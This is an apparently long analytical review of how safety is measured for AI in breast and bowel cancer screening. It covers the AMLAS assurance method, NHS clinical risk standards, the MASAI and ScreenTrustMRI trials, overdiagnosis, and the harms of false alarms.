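Laher and colleagues recommended AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues designed it at the University of York for any safety-critical use of machine learning, including self-driving cars (*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, 2021).

Before a developer begins, safety engineers and people who know the setting identify the hazards of the whole system, set its safety requirements and decide how much risk is acceptable. They might base that decision on the performance of the existing system, on published standards, or on the views of experts and users. The developer then goes through six stages:

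1. **Scoping.** The team decides which system safety requirements the AI component must help to meet. These requirements do not yet mention any metric.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns them into figures that it can test. Some concern performance. Others concern robustness, meaning how well the model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data.
3. **Data management.** The team specifies and collects data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
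4. **Model learning.** Engineers train the model, test it and adjust it until it meets the requirements.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the model again, on data that its developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the wider system and checks that the requirements still hold there.

At each stage the team writes down an argument and the evidence for it, and these together form the component's safety case. The team can return to an earlier stage at any point, for instance if verification shows that the training data were inadequate.

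Developers choose metrics at the second stage. For cancer screening, Hawkins and colleagues expect the requirements to include true positive and false positive rates that take into account how well human experts do the job and how closely they check the AI. The requirements must concern the outputs that matter for safety, "not just generic performance measures". The guidance gives the example of a car that misreads a 40 mph sign. Reading it as 30 is less dangerous than reading it as 70, but a simple error rate counts both errors the same. Sensitivity has a similar weakness because it gives every missed cancer equal weight.

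The third stage can change the figures too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the same model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled the correct answers by discussion instead of majority vote. They also describe a kidney failure model whose developers trained it on records that were 93.6% male, although doctors would also use it for women.

Keeping the verification data separate matters because developers often try many versions of a model. If they test every version on the same images and keep the one that scores best, its score will be partly luck. The UK NSC raised this problem when companies and doctors proposed a national test set, and said a developer could use such a set only a limited number of times.

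AMLAS covers only the AI component, and the component's safety case assumes that the system safety requirements are correct. If the people who analysed the pathway overlooked a hazard, a developer could follow all six stages and still test the wrong thing. There is also little evidence that AMLAS helps. Both firms in the workshops thought they could follow the method, but neither had done so, and the review did not examine whether AMLAS reduces injuries to patients.

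### The NHS supplement and clinical risk standards

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts AMLAS for health services. It recommends established techniques for finding hazards, such as the Structured What If Technique, where a group works through prompts that begin with "what if" or "how could". In breast screening, someone might ask what happens if the AI gives no result for an examination, or if an arbitrator dismisses a correct flag. NHS Digital wants clinicians to take part, because engineers alone are unlikely to find all the hazards.

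An AI model can perform well overall and still be unsafe for patients with rare conditions, a risk covered in the supplement under the heading "High performance ≠ to safe performance". If an uncommon type of breast cancer makes up 5% of all cases and a model misses every one, its overall sensitivity could still be as high as 95%, although it would be useless for women with that type. NHS Digital therefore asks manufacturers to justify each metric in terms of patient safety, and expects them to need several.

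The NHS also has two general safety standards for health software, described in NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that use their products. A manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must currently be a registered health or care professional. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* page lists the documents that show compliance with DCB0129: a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log, which tracks each hazard from discovery to monitoring.

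These standards require hazards to be documented, but they do not specify which performance metrics a manufacturer should use. Laher and colleagues found that Manufacturer A had not derived its metrics from system safety requirements, even though it was already preparing a safety case under DCB0129 and had told hospitals to complete DCB0160.

The current versions of the standards date from 2018. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, a weaker duty than having to comply. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 created a duty to comply and made it possible to extend that duty to IT suppliers. NHS England will probably use these powers when it revises the standards. Focus groups told it in 2025 that AI governance was one of the main gaps. It then held a public consultation on how to fill the gaps, which ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026 according to its *Review of digital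 clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Its questions included whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all, and whether the accompanying guidance should cover AI.

### A worked example, from harm to metric

Suppose a service plans to replace its second reader with AI and to arbitrate only when the AI and the first reader disagree. Among 100,000 women screened, two human readers find 900 cancers, and symptoms reveal another 300 (interval cancers) within three years, for a total of 1,200. These round numbers fit the English detection rate of 9 per 1,000 and the estimate in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* that about one in four cancers in screened UK women appears between screens.

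The hazard is that a woman with cancer is told her screen is clear, and the harm is that her cancer is treated late and she does worse as a result. Linking the hazard to the harm assumes that earlier treatment would have helped her, which is true of only some cancers.

The pathway requirement is that interval cancers be no more frequent than they are now, so the limit is 300 per 100,000 women over three years. This treats the existing service's level of risk as acceptable and assumes that its records are complete. It also ignores missed cancers that cause no symptoms before the next screen.

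The service could not easily check this requirement from its own results, because a count of 300 would often vary by chance by up to about 35 in either direction. A modest rise would be hard to recognise even after three years. The developer therefore needs a requirement for the AI that it can test beforehand.

**AI requirement.** Suppose the first reader flags 800 of the 1,200 cancers and misses 400. To match the present service, the new pathway must still find 900. Suppose also that arbitrators uphold three quarters of the cancers that come to them. Two AI models with the same sensitivity could then produce different results:

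| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers flagged by the first reader and the AI | 720 | 800 |
| Cancers flagged by the first reader only | 80 | 0 |
| Cancers flagged by the AI only | 160 | 80 |
| Sensitivity of the AI | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 900 | 860 |
| Cancers cleared | 300 | 340 |

Model 2 detects every cancer that the first reader finds, but few that the reader misses. With Model 2, the service would clear 40 more women with cancer than it does now. Some of those cancers would appear before the next screen, and the rest would go undetected until then. A developer who checked only the AI's overall sensitivity, as Manufacturer A may have done, would see no difference between the two models.

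The useful metric is sensitivity on the cancers that the first reader misses. Model 1 flags 160 of those 400, which just meets the 40% target. That target applies only if the AI also flags at least 90% of the cancers the first reader finds, so the developer has to test both figures.

The target also depends heavily on how often the arbitrators uphold the AI's flags. If they upheld only half of the cancers flagged by the AI alone, the AI would have to flag 240 of the 400, or 60%. If they upheld 30%, it would have to flag all 400, which is almost certainly impossible because some of those cancers will not have been visible on the images. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators upheld only about a quarter of the early flags on later interval cancers. A service with a similar rate might gain more from changing how its arbitrators work than from demanding a more sensitive AI.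 AMLAS allows this because a team can assign a safety requirement to any part of the system.

**Test data.** The developer needs past examinations from ordinary UK screening, taken on the types of X-ray machine the service uses. None of them can have been used to train the model. Each record must include the first reader's own decision and three years of follow-up. A collection containing only cancers found at screening would leave out most of the 400 cancers that matter here.

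The test must also be large. If the AI flags 45% of the cancers that the first reader missed, the developer needs about 380 such cancers for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 40%. At 400 such cancers per 100,000 women, that requires records from about 95,000 women. If the AI flags 50%, records from about 24,000 women would be enough. The calculation assumes that first readers and arbitrators will behave the same way with an AI as they did without one.

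A lower threshold makes the sensitivity target easier to reach but sends more healthy women's examinations to arbitration. The developer therefore needs a second requirement to limit the recall rate, derived in the same way from the hazard of needless tests. It can then use its development data to find the highest threshold that meets the sensitivity target with some margin. It should fix that threshold before running the final test on the verification data. If no threshold satisfies both requirements, the model is not good enough for this role, even if its AUC is high.

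**Examinations the AI can't read.** All these figures describe only the images that the AI processes. Sending the rest to a second human reader needs its own safety requirement and a test of the software that does it. The test should cover every reason for exclusion. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the exclusions for the Google system also included images smaller than 3,000 × 2,000 pixels and examinations that the first reader had marked for repeat because of poor quality.

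## Does finding more cancers mean less harm?

Finding more cancers reduces harm only if earlier diagnosis helps the women diagnosed. Some cancers do far less damage when doctors find them early. Others would have been just as treatable at the next screen, and some would never have caused symptoms. The cancer detection rate counts them all equally. The best evidence on what AI adds comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial that counted interval cancers as well as those found at screening.

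### The MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports the main result of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. The analysis excluded 19 of the women.

The AI was Transpara, the product that Elhakim and colleagues tested in Denmark. It scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. Every examination therefore had at least one human reader, so the trial does not support letting the software clear women by itself.

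| | AI support | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| – invasive | 270 | 217 |
| – in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| – invasive | 75 | 89 |
| – in situ | 7 | 4 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations* gives the total number of cancers found at screening and how many were invasive. The in-situ counts are the difference between the two. Gommers and colleagues report interval cancers as rates, 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, which work out to 82 and 93 cancers in groups of about 53,000 women. The totals are consistent with the published sensitivities of 80.5% with AI support (338 / 420) and 73.8% without (262 / 355).

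The trial mainly tested whether AI support led to more interval cancers. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI support would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it stayed below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support narrowly met this criterion.

A 20% rise from the control group's rate would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether a programme should tolerate that many can't be decided by statistics alone, and a safety case that relied on this trial would need to justify the 20% margin. The confidence interval runs from about 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to about 32 more. MASAI is good evidence against a large rise in interval cancers, but it does not establish that they fell.

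Much of the coverage missed this distinction. *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) described "significant decreases" in interval cancer rates. *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026), from Transpara's maker ScreenPoint Medical, said the software contributed to a 12% reduction. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* went further, calling MASAI the first time AI had "been shown to improve the outcomes of patients with breast cancer".

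The p-value for the difference was 0.41. If AI support had no effect on interval cancers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority". A trial with an 80% chance of confirming a true fall of this size would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had. The result also concerns diagnoses, not how long or how well the women lived.

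### Where the extra sensitivity came from

The sensitivity result has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031), but it is harder to interpret as a reduction in harm. Compared with the control group, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so 65 more women were diagnosed with cancer.

Randomisation should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers at the start. Some of the 65 extra cancers diagnosed in the AI group may be due to chance, because totals of this size can easily differ by 50 or so. The others probably correspond to similar cancers in the control group that went undiagnosed during the follow-up. Some of those would be found at the next screen or through later symptoms. The rest would never be found without AI, and their equivalents in the AI group are overdiagnosed.

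If AI support had only moved 11 cancers from the interval group to the screen-detected group, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% (262 / 355) to 76.9% (273 / 355). Adding the other 65 cancers to the numerator and denominator brings it to 80.5% (338 / 420). More than half of the gain therefore comes from cancers whose early detection may or may not have helped anyone.

Sensitivity could have risen without any fall in interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the 76 extra detections would still have raised sensitivity to 78.4% (338 / 431), even if all 76 were overdiagnoses.

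The sensitivity formula has a different weakness for in-situ cancers. Radiologists with AI support found 68 of them, about 50% more than the 45 found in the control group, yet sensitivity was 91% (68 / 75) with AI and 92% (45 / 49) in the control group. As in the Danish study, in-situ cancers that the readers missed probably remained undiagnosed and so were left out of the calculation. For invasive cancer, sensitivity was 78% with AI and 71% in the control group. Gommers and colleagues also report higher sensitivity for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ.

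### Interval cancers as a measure of harm

Interval cancers are the better sign of harm from missed cancers because each one made a woman ill after she was given the all-clear. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* links them to more aggressive tumours, more invasive treatment and higher mortality than screen-detected cancers. Finding harmless disease can raise a service's detection rate or sensitivity, but it can't lower its interval cancer rate.

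*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on past Norwegian examinations. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for version 1.7, which MASAI used. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one. A buyer who looked only at screen-detected cancers would see a clear improvement, even though the newer version was no better at flagging the cancers that readers had missed.

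The main drawback of interval cancers as a safety metric is that they are rare. The MASAI trial included more than 100,000 women but recorded only 175, too few to measure a modest change. They also take a long time to collect. MASAI's first detection results came out in August 2023, and its interval cancer results came out almost two and a half years later, when a newer version of the software was already available.

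Some interval cancers were not visible at screening. A high AI score on the earlier mammogram is weak evidence that a particular cancer was visible, because the software may have flagged something harmless elsewhere in the breast. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, a study of the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. Two radiologists judged whether each cancer had been visible, and then checked whether the AI had marked the right place.

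The interval cancer rate also depends on how often women are screened. A programme that screened every year instead of every three would have fewer interval cancers with the same readers and software, because there would be less time between screens. A missed cancer that grows slowly may cause no symptoms before the next appointment. If the next screen finds it, it counts as a success, even if it has spread to the lymph nodes by then.

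A simple count also doesn't show how serious the interval cancers were, so Gommers and colleagues compared the types found in each group. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89 in the control group), fewer cancers larger than 2 cm (38 against 48) and fewer invasive cancers outside the luminal A subtype (43 against 59). Luminal A cancers are sensitive to hormones, usually grow slowly and have the best outlook. The other subtypes include triple-negative cancer, which lacks the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs act on. The AI group had 12 of these and the control group had 16.

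The researchers see this as a potential clinical benefit because AI support may have led to earlier diagnosis of clinically relevant cancers, which might allow gentler treatment and a better prognosis. The results fit that explanation, since the entire reduction in invasive interval cancers occurred in non-luminal A subtypes, for which early diagnosis is likely to matter most. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if AI had found only harmless disease.

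But the counts are small. A simple calculation from them gives the 27% fall in the more aggressive subtypes a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 51% fall to an 8% rise. These comparisons, which Gommers and colleagues present as descriptive, are best treated as a reason to expect a benefit and to look for it in a larger trial.

The radiologists Hall interviewed about the trial were mostly favourable but pointed out other limits. Stamatia Destounis noted that there are no data yet on later screening rounds, and Wendie Berg said it was unclear whether the benefits would last. A first round with AI may find slow-growing cancers that earlier readers had missed. Later rounds would then find fewer, and the 29% rise in detection would shrink.

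### How many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed?

A long-running randomised trial gives the best estimate of overdiagnosis. Suppose researchers invite 10,000 women for screening for ten years and leave another 10,000 unscreened. They then stop screening and follow everyone for ten more years.

| Cancers diagnosed so far | Screened | Not screened | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When screening stops | 300 | 240 | 60 |
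| Ten years later | 520 | 500 | 20 |

The early excess of 60 cancers includes both overdiagnosed cancers and cancers that screening found sooner. Over the next ten years, more cancers are diagnosed in the unscreened women as their tumours grow and cause symptoms, and the excess falls to 20. This remaining excess is the estimate of overdiagnosis.

Even with perfect data, researchers can report this result as very different percentages. The 20 overdiagnosed cancers are 4% of all cancers diagnosed in the screened group over 20 years and 7% of those diagnosed while screening lasted. If screening itself found 200 cancers, the 20 are 10% of that number. A researcher who stopped counting when screening stopped would count all 60 extra cancers as overdiagnosed and report 20%.

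Published estimates of overdiagnosis vary partly for this reason. In 2012, the Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening used the same trials to estimate that overdiagnosis accounted for about 11% of the cancers diagnosed from the start of screening to the end of follow-up, and about 19% of those diagnosed during the screening period.

Estimates of overdiagnosis also depend on whether researchers count in-situ cancers. If a trial offers its control group a screen at the end, some of those women will be overdiagnosed too, which shrinks the excess of cancers in the screened group. Studies without a randomised control group have to estimate how many cancers there would have been without screening, a number that depends on trends in obesity, hormone treatment and age at first birth.

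Researchers can also model how cancers grow and how long women live. Ryser, Lange and colleagues did this with US records in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (2022), and estimated that about 15% of cancers found through screening every two years were overdiagnosed. In more than half of these cases, the cancer was growing, but the woman would have died of something else before it caused symptoms. Overdiagnosis therefore depends on a woman's age and general health as well as her tumour.

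For MASAI, the equivalent test is to keep counting cancers in both groups. If AI support found the 65 extra cancers early, the control group should catch up over the following years. If the gap persists, many of the 65 were overdiagnosed. The test works only while the control group is screened without AI. Once a programme uses AI for everyone, it will find similar harmless cancers in the control group, and the totals will converge whether or not overdiagnosis occurred. Programmes that adopt AI quickly may therefore lose their best chance to measure overdiagnosis.

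Until then, the types of cancer provide some indirect evidence. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Commenting on the early results in 2023 in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial*, Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening, pointed to the rise in ductal carcinoma in situ as a possible sign of overdiagnosis. He wanted to see the cancers by grade and biological subtype, and said that similar distributions in the two groups would lessen the concern. medwireNews (2023) reported that other commentators wanted to know whether the in-situ cancers reflected overdiagnosis.

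Grade describes how abnormal the cells look under a microscope. Low-grade cancers tend to grow slowly, so a woman with one is more likely to die of something else before it harms her. High-grade carcinoma in situ is more likely to become invasive, and finding it early is more likely to help. A rise in detections would be a bad sign if it were mostly low-grade in-situ disease, but a rise in detections of small, high-grade invasive cancers would be a good sign.

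In the final figures, in-situ cancers made up 20% of cancers found with AI support and 17% without it. This fairly small shift partly meets Duffy's test. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, draws a more confident conclusion. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel takes to suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis".

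The panel may be right, but small size and clear lymph nodes are weak evidence for its view, because an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would probably look the same. The number of overdiagnosed women can also rise while the mix of cancers stays the same. If one in ten screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed in each group, the control group would have about 26 overdiagnosed cancers and the AI group about 34, because the AI group had more cancers of every kind.

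The evidence also doesn't show that the 65 unexplained cancers were mostly harmless. Breast cancers can be visible on a mammogram for several years before they cause symptoms, so two years of follow-up would miss much of any benefit from finding them early. Longer follow-up of the Spanish trial in which AI cleared low-risk examinations can't separate early detection from overdiagnosis, because the trial had no group screened without AI for comparison.

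### ScreenTrustMRI and "early detection failure"

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used a broader measure of harm from missed cancers. Its AI tool, AISmartDensity, looks for women who may have cancer even though readers passed their mammograms as normal. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool as a combination of three models that assess a woman's underlying risk, the chance that dense tissue is hiding a tumour, and any suspicious signs on the image.

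*The Lancet* published the final results on 30 November 2026. The tool scored the normal mammograms of 59,810 women and rated 4,555 of the women (7.6%) as high risk (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). Of these, 1,315 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned them either to be offered magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which is more sensitive than mammography, or to have ordinary screening alone.

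The main outcome over 27 months was "early detection failure", which Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, defines as an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. It occurred in 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it.

The definition fixes one weakness of interval cancers as a measure by also counting missed cancers that are large or already spreading when the next screen finds them. It also ignores small cancers that have not spread, so a programme can't improve its score by finding more of them. But it counts a 16 mm tumour found at a routine screen the same as an aggressive interval cancer. This mattered little in this trial, because interval cancers accounted for 19.4 of the 21.3 failures avoided per 1,000 women.

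The outcome seems to count only cancers found later, not those found by the extra MRI scan itself. In their interim paper, Salim and colleagues reported that the scan found 36 cancers among the 559 women scanned. Three had spread to the lymph nodes, and one was an invasive cancer 50 mm across. If all of these had counted as failures, the rate in the MRI group would almost certainly exceed 4.8 per 1,000, which represents only about three women.

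That choice is defensible, because a woman whose large cancer shows up on MRI soon after her mammogram is better off than one who waits two years for a diagnosis. But it means that a cancer of the same size can count as a failure in one group and a success in the other. The fivefold difference shows that MRI brought diagnoses forward, not that five times fewer women had advanced disease.

The extra cancers also outnumbered the failures avoided. The 36 cancers amount to about 54 per 1,000 women assigned to MRI, while failures fell by about 21 per 1,000. The remaining women had cancers that ordinary screening might have found later at a harmless size, or that might never have caused symptoms. Of the 35 cancers that surgeons had removed by the time of the interim paper, 5 were purely in situ and only 5 were grade 3, the most abnormal. Most were grade 2, which leaves open whether some were overdiagnosed.

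Strand, the senior researcher on ScreenTrustMRI, and his colleagues compared its results with those of DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI and 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE. The AI probably picked out women at higher risk than density alone would have, although comparing two separate trials gives only a rough guide.

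AI selection would still leave many cancers missed. Gudmundsson reports that early detection failure affected just under 3 per 1,000 women whom the tool rated as low risk, which implies about 160 failures among roughly 55,000 women. Without MRI, the 4,555 high-risk women would have had about 120 failures, if those who volunteered were typical. Scanning all 4,555 would then prevent a little over a third of the combined total.

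Хусаинов points out in *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди* that the trial took place at a single hospital and that two of its researchers co-founded a company that develops AI for breast imaging. Regulators have not approved the tool for clinical use. Nobody yet knows whether the earlier diagnoses will prevent deaths, and a separate study gives reason for caution. In that study, described in AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026), MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancer.

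### More polyps in bowel screening

Bowel screening raises the same problem one stage earlier, because it mainly looks for adenomas, benign polyps that can turn into cancer over many years. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera and removes any adenomas they find. AI software can analyse the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

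*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, names colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas where AI assistance has the strongest evidence of benefit, from randomised trials. The colonoscopy trials show that AI raises the adenoma detection rate, but whether patients benefit much depends on which additional adenomas it finds.

*Real-time automatic detection system increases colonoscopic polyp and adenoma detection rates* (Wang, Berzin and colleagues, 2019) reports an early trial in China that randomised 1,058 patients. The adenoma detection rate was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without. Most of the rise came from diminutive adenomas (5 mm or less), of which doctors found 185 with AI and 102 without. They also found more of the larger adenomas, 77 against 58, but chance could explain that difference. They found 114 hyperplastic polyps, which rarely become cancer, with AI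 and 52 without.

Later trials have also generally found many more small polyps but little or no clear change in advanced lesions, which are adenomas that are large or have other features that make cancer more likely. The adenoma detection rate can't show this difference, because a patient with one 3 mm adenoma adds as much to it as a patient with one 20 mm adenoma.

The evidence for using the detection rate as a sign of safety comes from comparisons between doctors. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, found that patients of doctors with higher detection rates were less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. Each extra percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk. But a doctor with a high rate is probably thorough in general and so also finds more of the dangerous lesions. The same relationship may not hold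 if software raises the rate mainly by pointing out tiny polyps.

*Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2025) is a guideline that draws on 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 participants. None of the trials measured whether AI prevented bowel cancer, so the guideline panel also used a computer model that followed 100,000 simulated people in their sixties for ten years. In the simulation, AI assistance had little or no effect on bowel cancer cases or deaths, but the panel had low confidence in these estimates.

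The burden on patients was easier to predict. Doctors schedule follow-up colonoscopies based on the number and type of polyps they find, so finding more small adenomas puts more people under surveillance. Each repeat examination requires unpleasant preparation and carries a small risk of bleeding or a torn bowel. The panel suggested that doctors not use the software routinely, because the benefits were small and uncertain while the extra colonoscopies would affect many people. The recommendation was weak, meaning that well-informed patients could reasonably choose differently. For example, someone who greatly fears bowel cancer and does not mind repeat examinations might still prefer a colonoscopy with AI.

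## Which figures show the harm done by false alarms?

Most women who have a false alarm need only extra images. *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral* (Voogd, Molnar and colleagues, 2024) covers 12,878 Dutch women who had a false alarm between 2009 and 2019 and were still eligible for screening. Of these, 69.8% had imaging only, 28.4% had a needle biopsy and 1.8% had a surgical biopsy.

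Needle biopsies are generally safe. Surgical biopsies carry a 4% to 6% risk of infection and a 2% to 10% risk of a haematoma (a pool of blood in the tissue), according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Biopsies can also have lasting effects. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 Norwegian women who had had a false alarm. Of the 30 who had a biopsy, 8 had pain in the breast and 10 had reduced sexual sensitivity. Biopsies were probably more often surgical then than now.

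### Anxiety

In *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography*, Brodersen and Siersma (2013) followed 272 Danish women with false alarms for three years. They compared these women with others who had clear results at the same clinics on the same days, and with women who turned out to have cancer. The questionnaire, written for breast screening, covered 12 outcomes, including anxiety, sleep and sexuality.

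On an anxiety scale from 0 to 18, women waiting for further tests scored 5.8 points higher than women with clear screens. A month after the all-clear, the gap was 2.4 points. The differences generally kept shrinking, but after three years the women with false alarms still scored worse on all 12 outcomes. On 4 of the 12, the difference met the study's strict test for statistical significance (p < 0.01). Four of the outcomes count any change in outlook, for better or worse, so a woman who felt calmer afterwards would also count as affected.

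Other researchers have found milder effects. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* cites a US study in which anxiety rose only briefly, and suggests that the choice of questionnaire may explain why the Danish results differ. The US researchers asked six questions about anxiety in general, while the Danish questionnaire asked about the effects of screening. In the Norwegian interviews, 29% of women with a false alarm were anxious about breast cancer 18 months later, against 13% of women with clear screens. Yet most women with a false alarm looked back on it as one of many minor stresses, and 98% said they would attend again. Seven (5%) called it the worst thing they had ever experienced. These results can all be true if general anxiety soon passes for most women but worry about breast cancer persists in a minority.

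In *Diagnostic Invasiveness and Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Mammography*, Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen used data from 252 of the Danish women to test whether having a biopsy causes more distress than having only imaging. They compared the two groups on 12 outcomes at five points in time, and none of the 60 differences was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and some earlier studies had found one. Still, if distress depends mainly on the recall itself, a service that counts only biopsies will miss most of that distress.

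### Failure to return

A false alarm can also contribute to a late diagnosis if it discourages a woman from further screening. *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti, 2024) describes a US study of more than 3.5 million mammograms from over a million women. The figure for extra imaging alone comes from Scimex's *Receiving a false-positive on a breast cancer screen might discourage women*.

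| Result of the mammogram | Women who returned for screening within 30 months |
| --- | --- |
| Clear | 77% |
| False alarm, extra imaging only | 75% |
| False alarm, biopsy advised | 67% |
| False alarm, repeat mammogram in six months advised | 61% |
| The same advice after two screens in a row | 56% |

Attendance fell more among women told to come back in six months than among women told to have a biopsy. One possible reason is that a biopsy gives an answer fairly quickly, while women told to come back remain uncertain for months.

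Part of the American drop may be due to women having mammograms elsewhere. In the Dutch study by Voogd and colleagues, 83.6% of women who had only imaging returned to the screening programme, compared with 76.1% after a needle biopsy and 70.0% after a surgical one. Including hospital mammograms raised these figures to 91.2%, 91.6% and 93.6%, because many of the women who had biopsies had left the programme for hospital follow-up.

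Stopping mammograms altogether is riskier for women who have had a false alarm than for most women. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* reports that women with a false alarm had a raised risk of breast cancer for up to 20 years, and a raised risk of dying from it. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which women who did not return after a false alarm had about three times the odds of an interval cancer.

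### The risk over ten screens

A woman attends screening many times, so her chance of at least one false alarm is much higher than the rate for a single screen. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) estimated this risk from nearly 3 million US examinations of 903,495 women. It compared ordinary digital mammography with tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a three-dimensional image.

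| At least one false alarm in ten years leading to | Digital, every year | Tomosynthesis, every year | Digital, every two years | Tomosynthesis, every two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 56.3% | 49.6% | 38.1% | 35.7% |
| Advice to repeat imaging after a few months | 17.8% | 16.6% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Advice to have a biopsy | 11.7% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 6.6% |

The risk of a false recall at a single yearly digital screen was 8.2%. If that risk were the same each time and independent of earlier results, the chance of at least one false recall over ten screens would be 1 − 0.918¹⁰, or 57%, close to the published figure. The true totals are somewhat higher than those in the table, because Ho and colleagues left out each woman's first mammogram, when false alarms are most common.

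The risk is lower in England, where services recall fewer women and screen them less often. About 3 in every 100 women screened have a false alarm, so by the same calculation, a woman has roughly a one in five chance of at least one false alarm over seven screens.

### Why the recall rate is an imperfect sign of harm

The recall rate is the easiest of these figures to collect, but it counts useful and needless recalls together. In the US data that Ho and colleagues cite, 12% of digital screens led to a recall and 4.4% of those recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, so there were about 22 false alarms for each cancer. In the Dutch programme, 2.7% of screens led to a recall and there were about 3 false alarms for each cancer. A recalled woman in the Netherlands was about five times as likely to have cancer as one in the US.

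The recall rate also counts women who need only an extra image together with women who are advised to have a biopsy. Over ten yearly screens, the risk of a false recall was 6.7 percentage points lower with tomosynthesis than with digital mammography, but the risk of being advised to have an unnecessary biopsy was only 0.5 points lower. A hospital that switched to tomosynthesis and tracked only its recall rate might therefore overestimate how many women had avoided an unnecessary biopsy.

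The most dangerous weakness of the recall rate is that it also falls when readers miss more cancers. In the earlier example, a service screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. If its recalls fell from 400 to 300, readers might have become better at recognising harmless shadows, or they might have started to ignore a faint sign that sometimes means cancer.

| | Before | Better reading | More missed cancers |
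| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women recalled | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Cancers found | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| False alarms | 340 | 240 | 250 |
| Recall rate | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Specificity | 96.6% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 20% | 16.7% |

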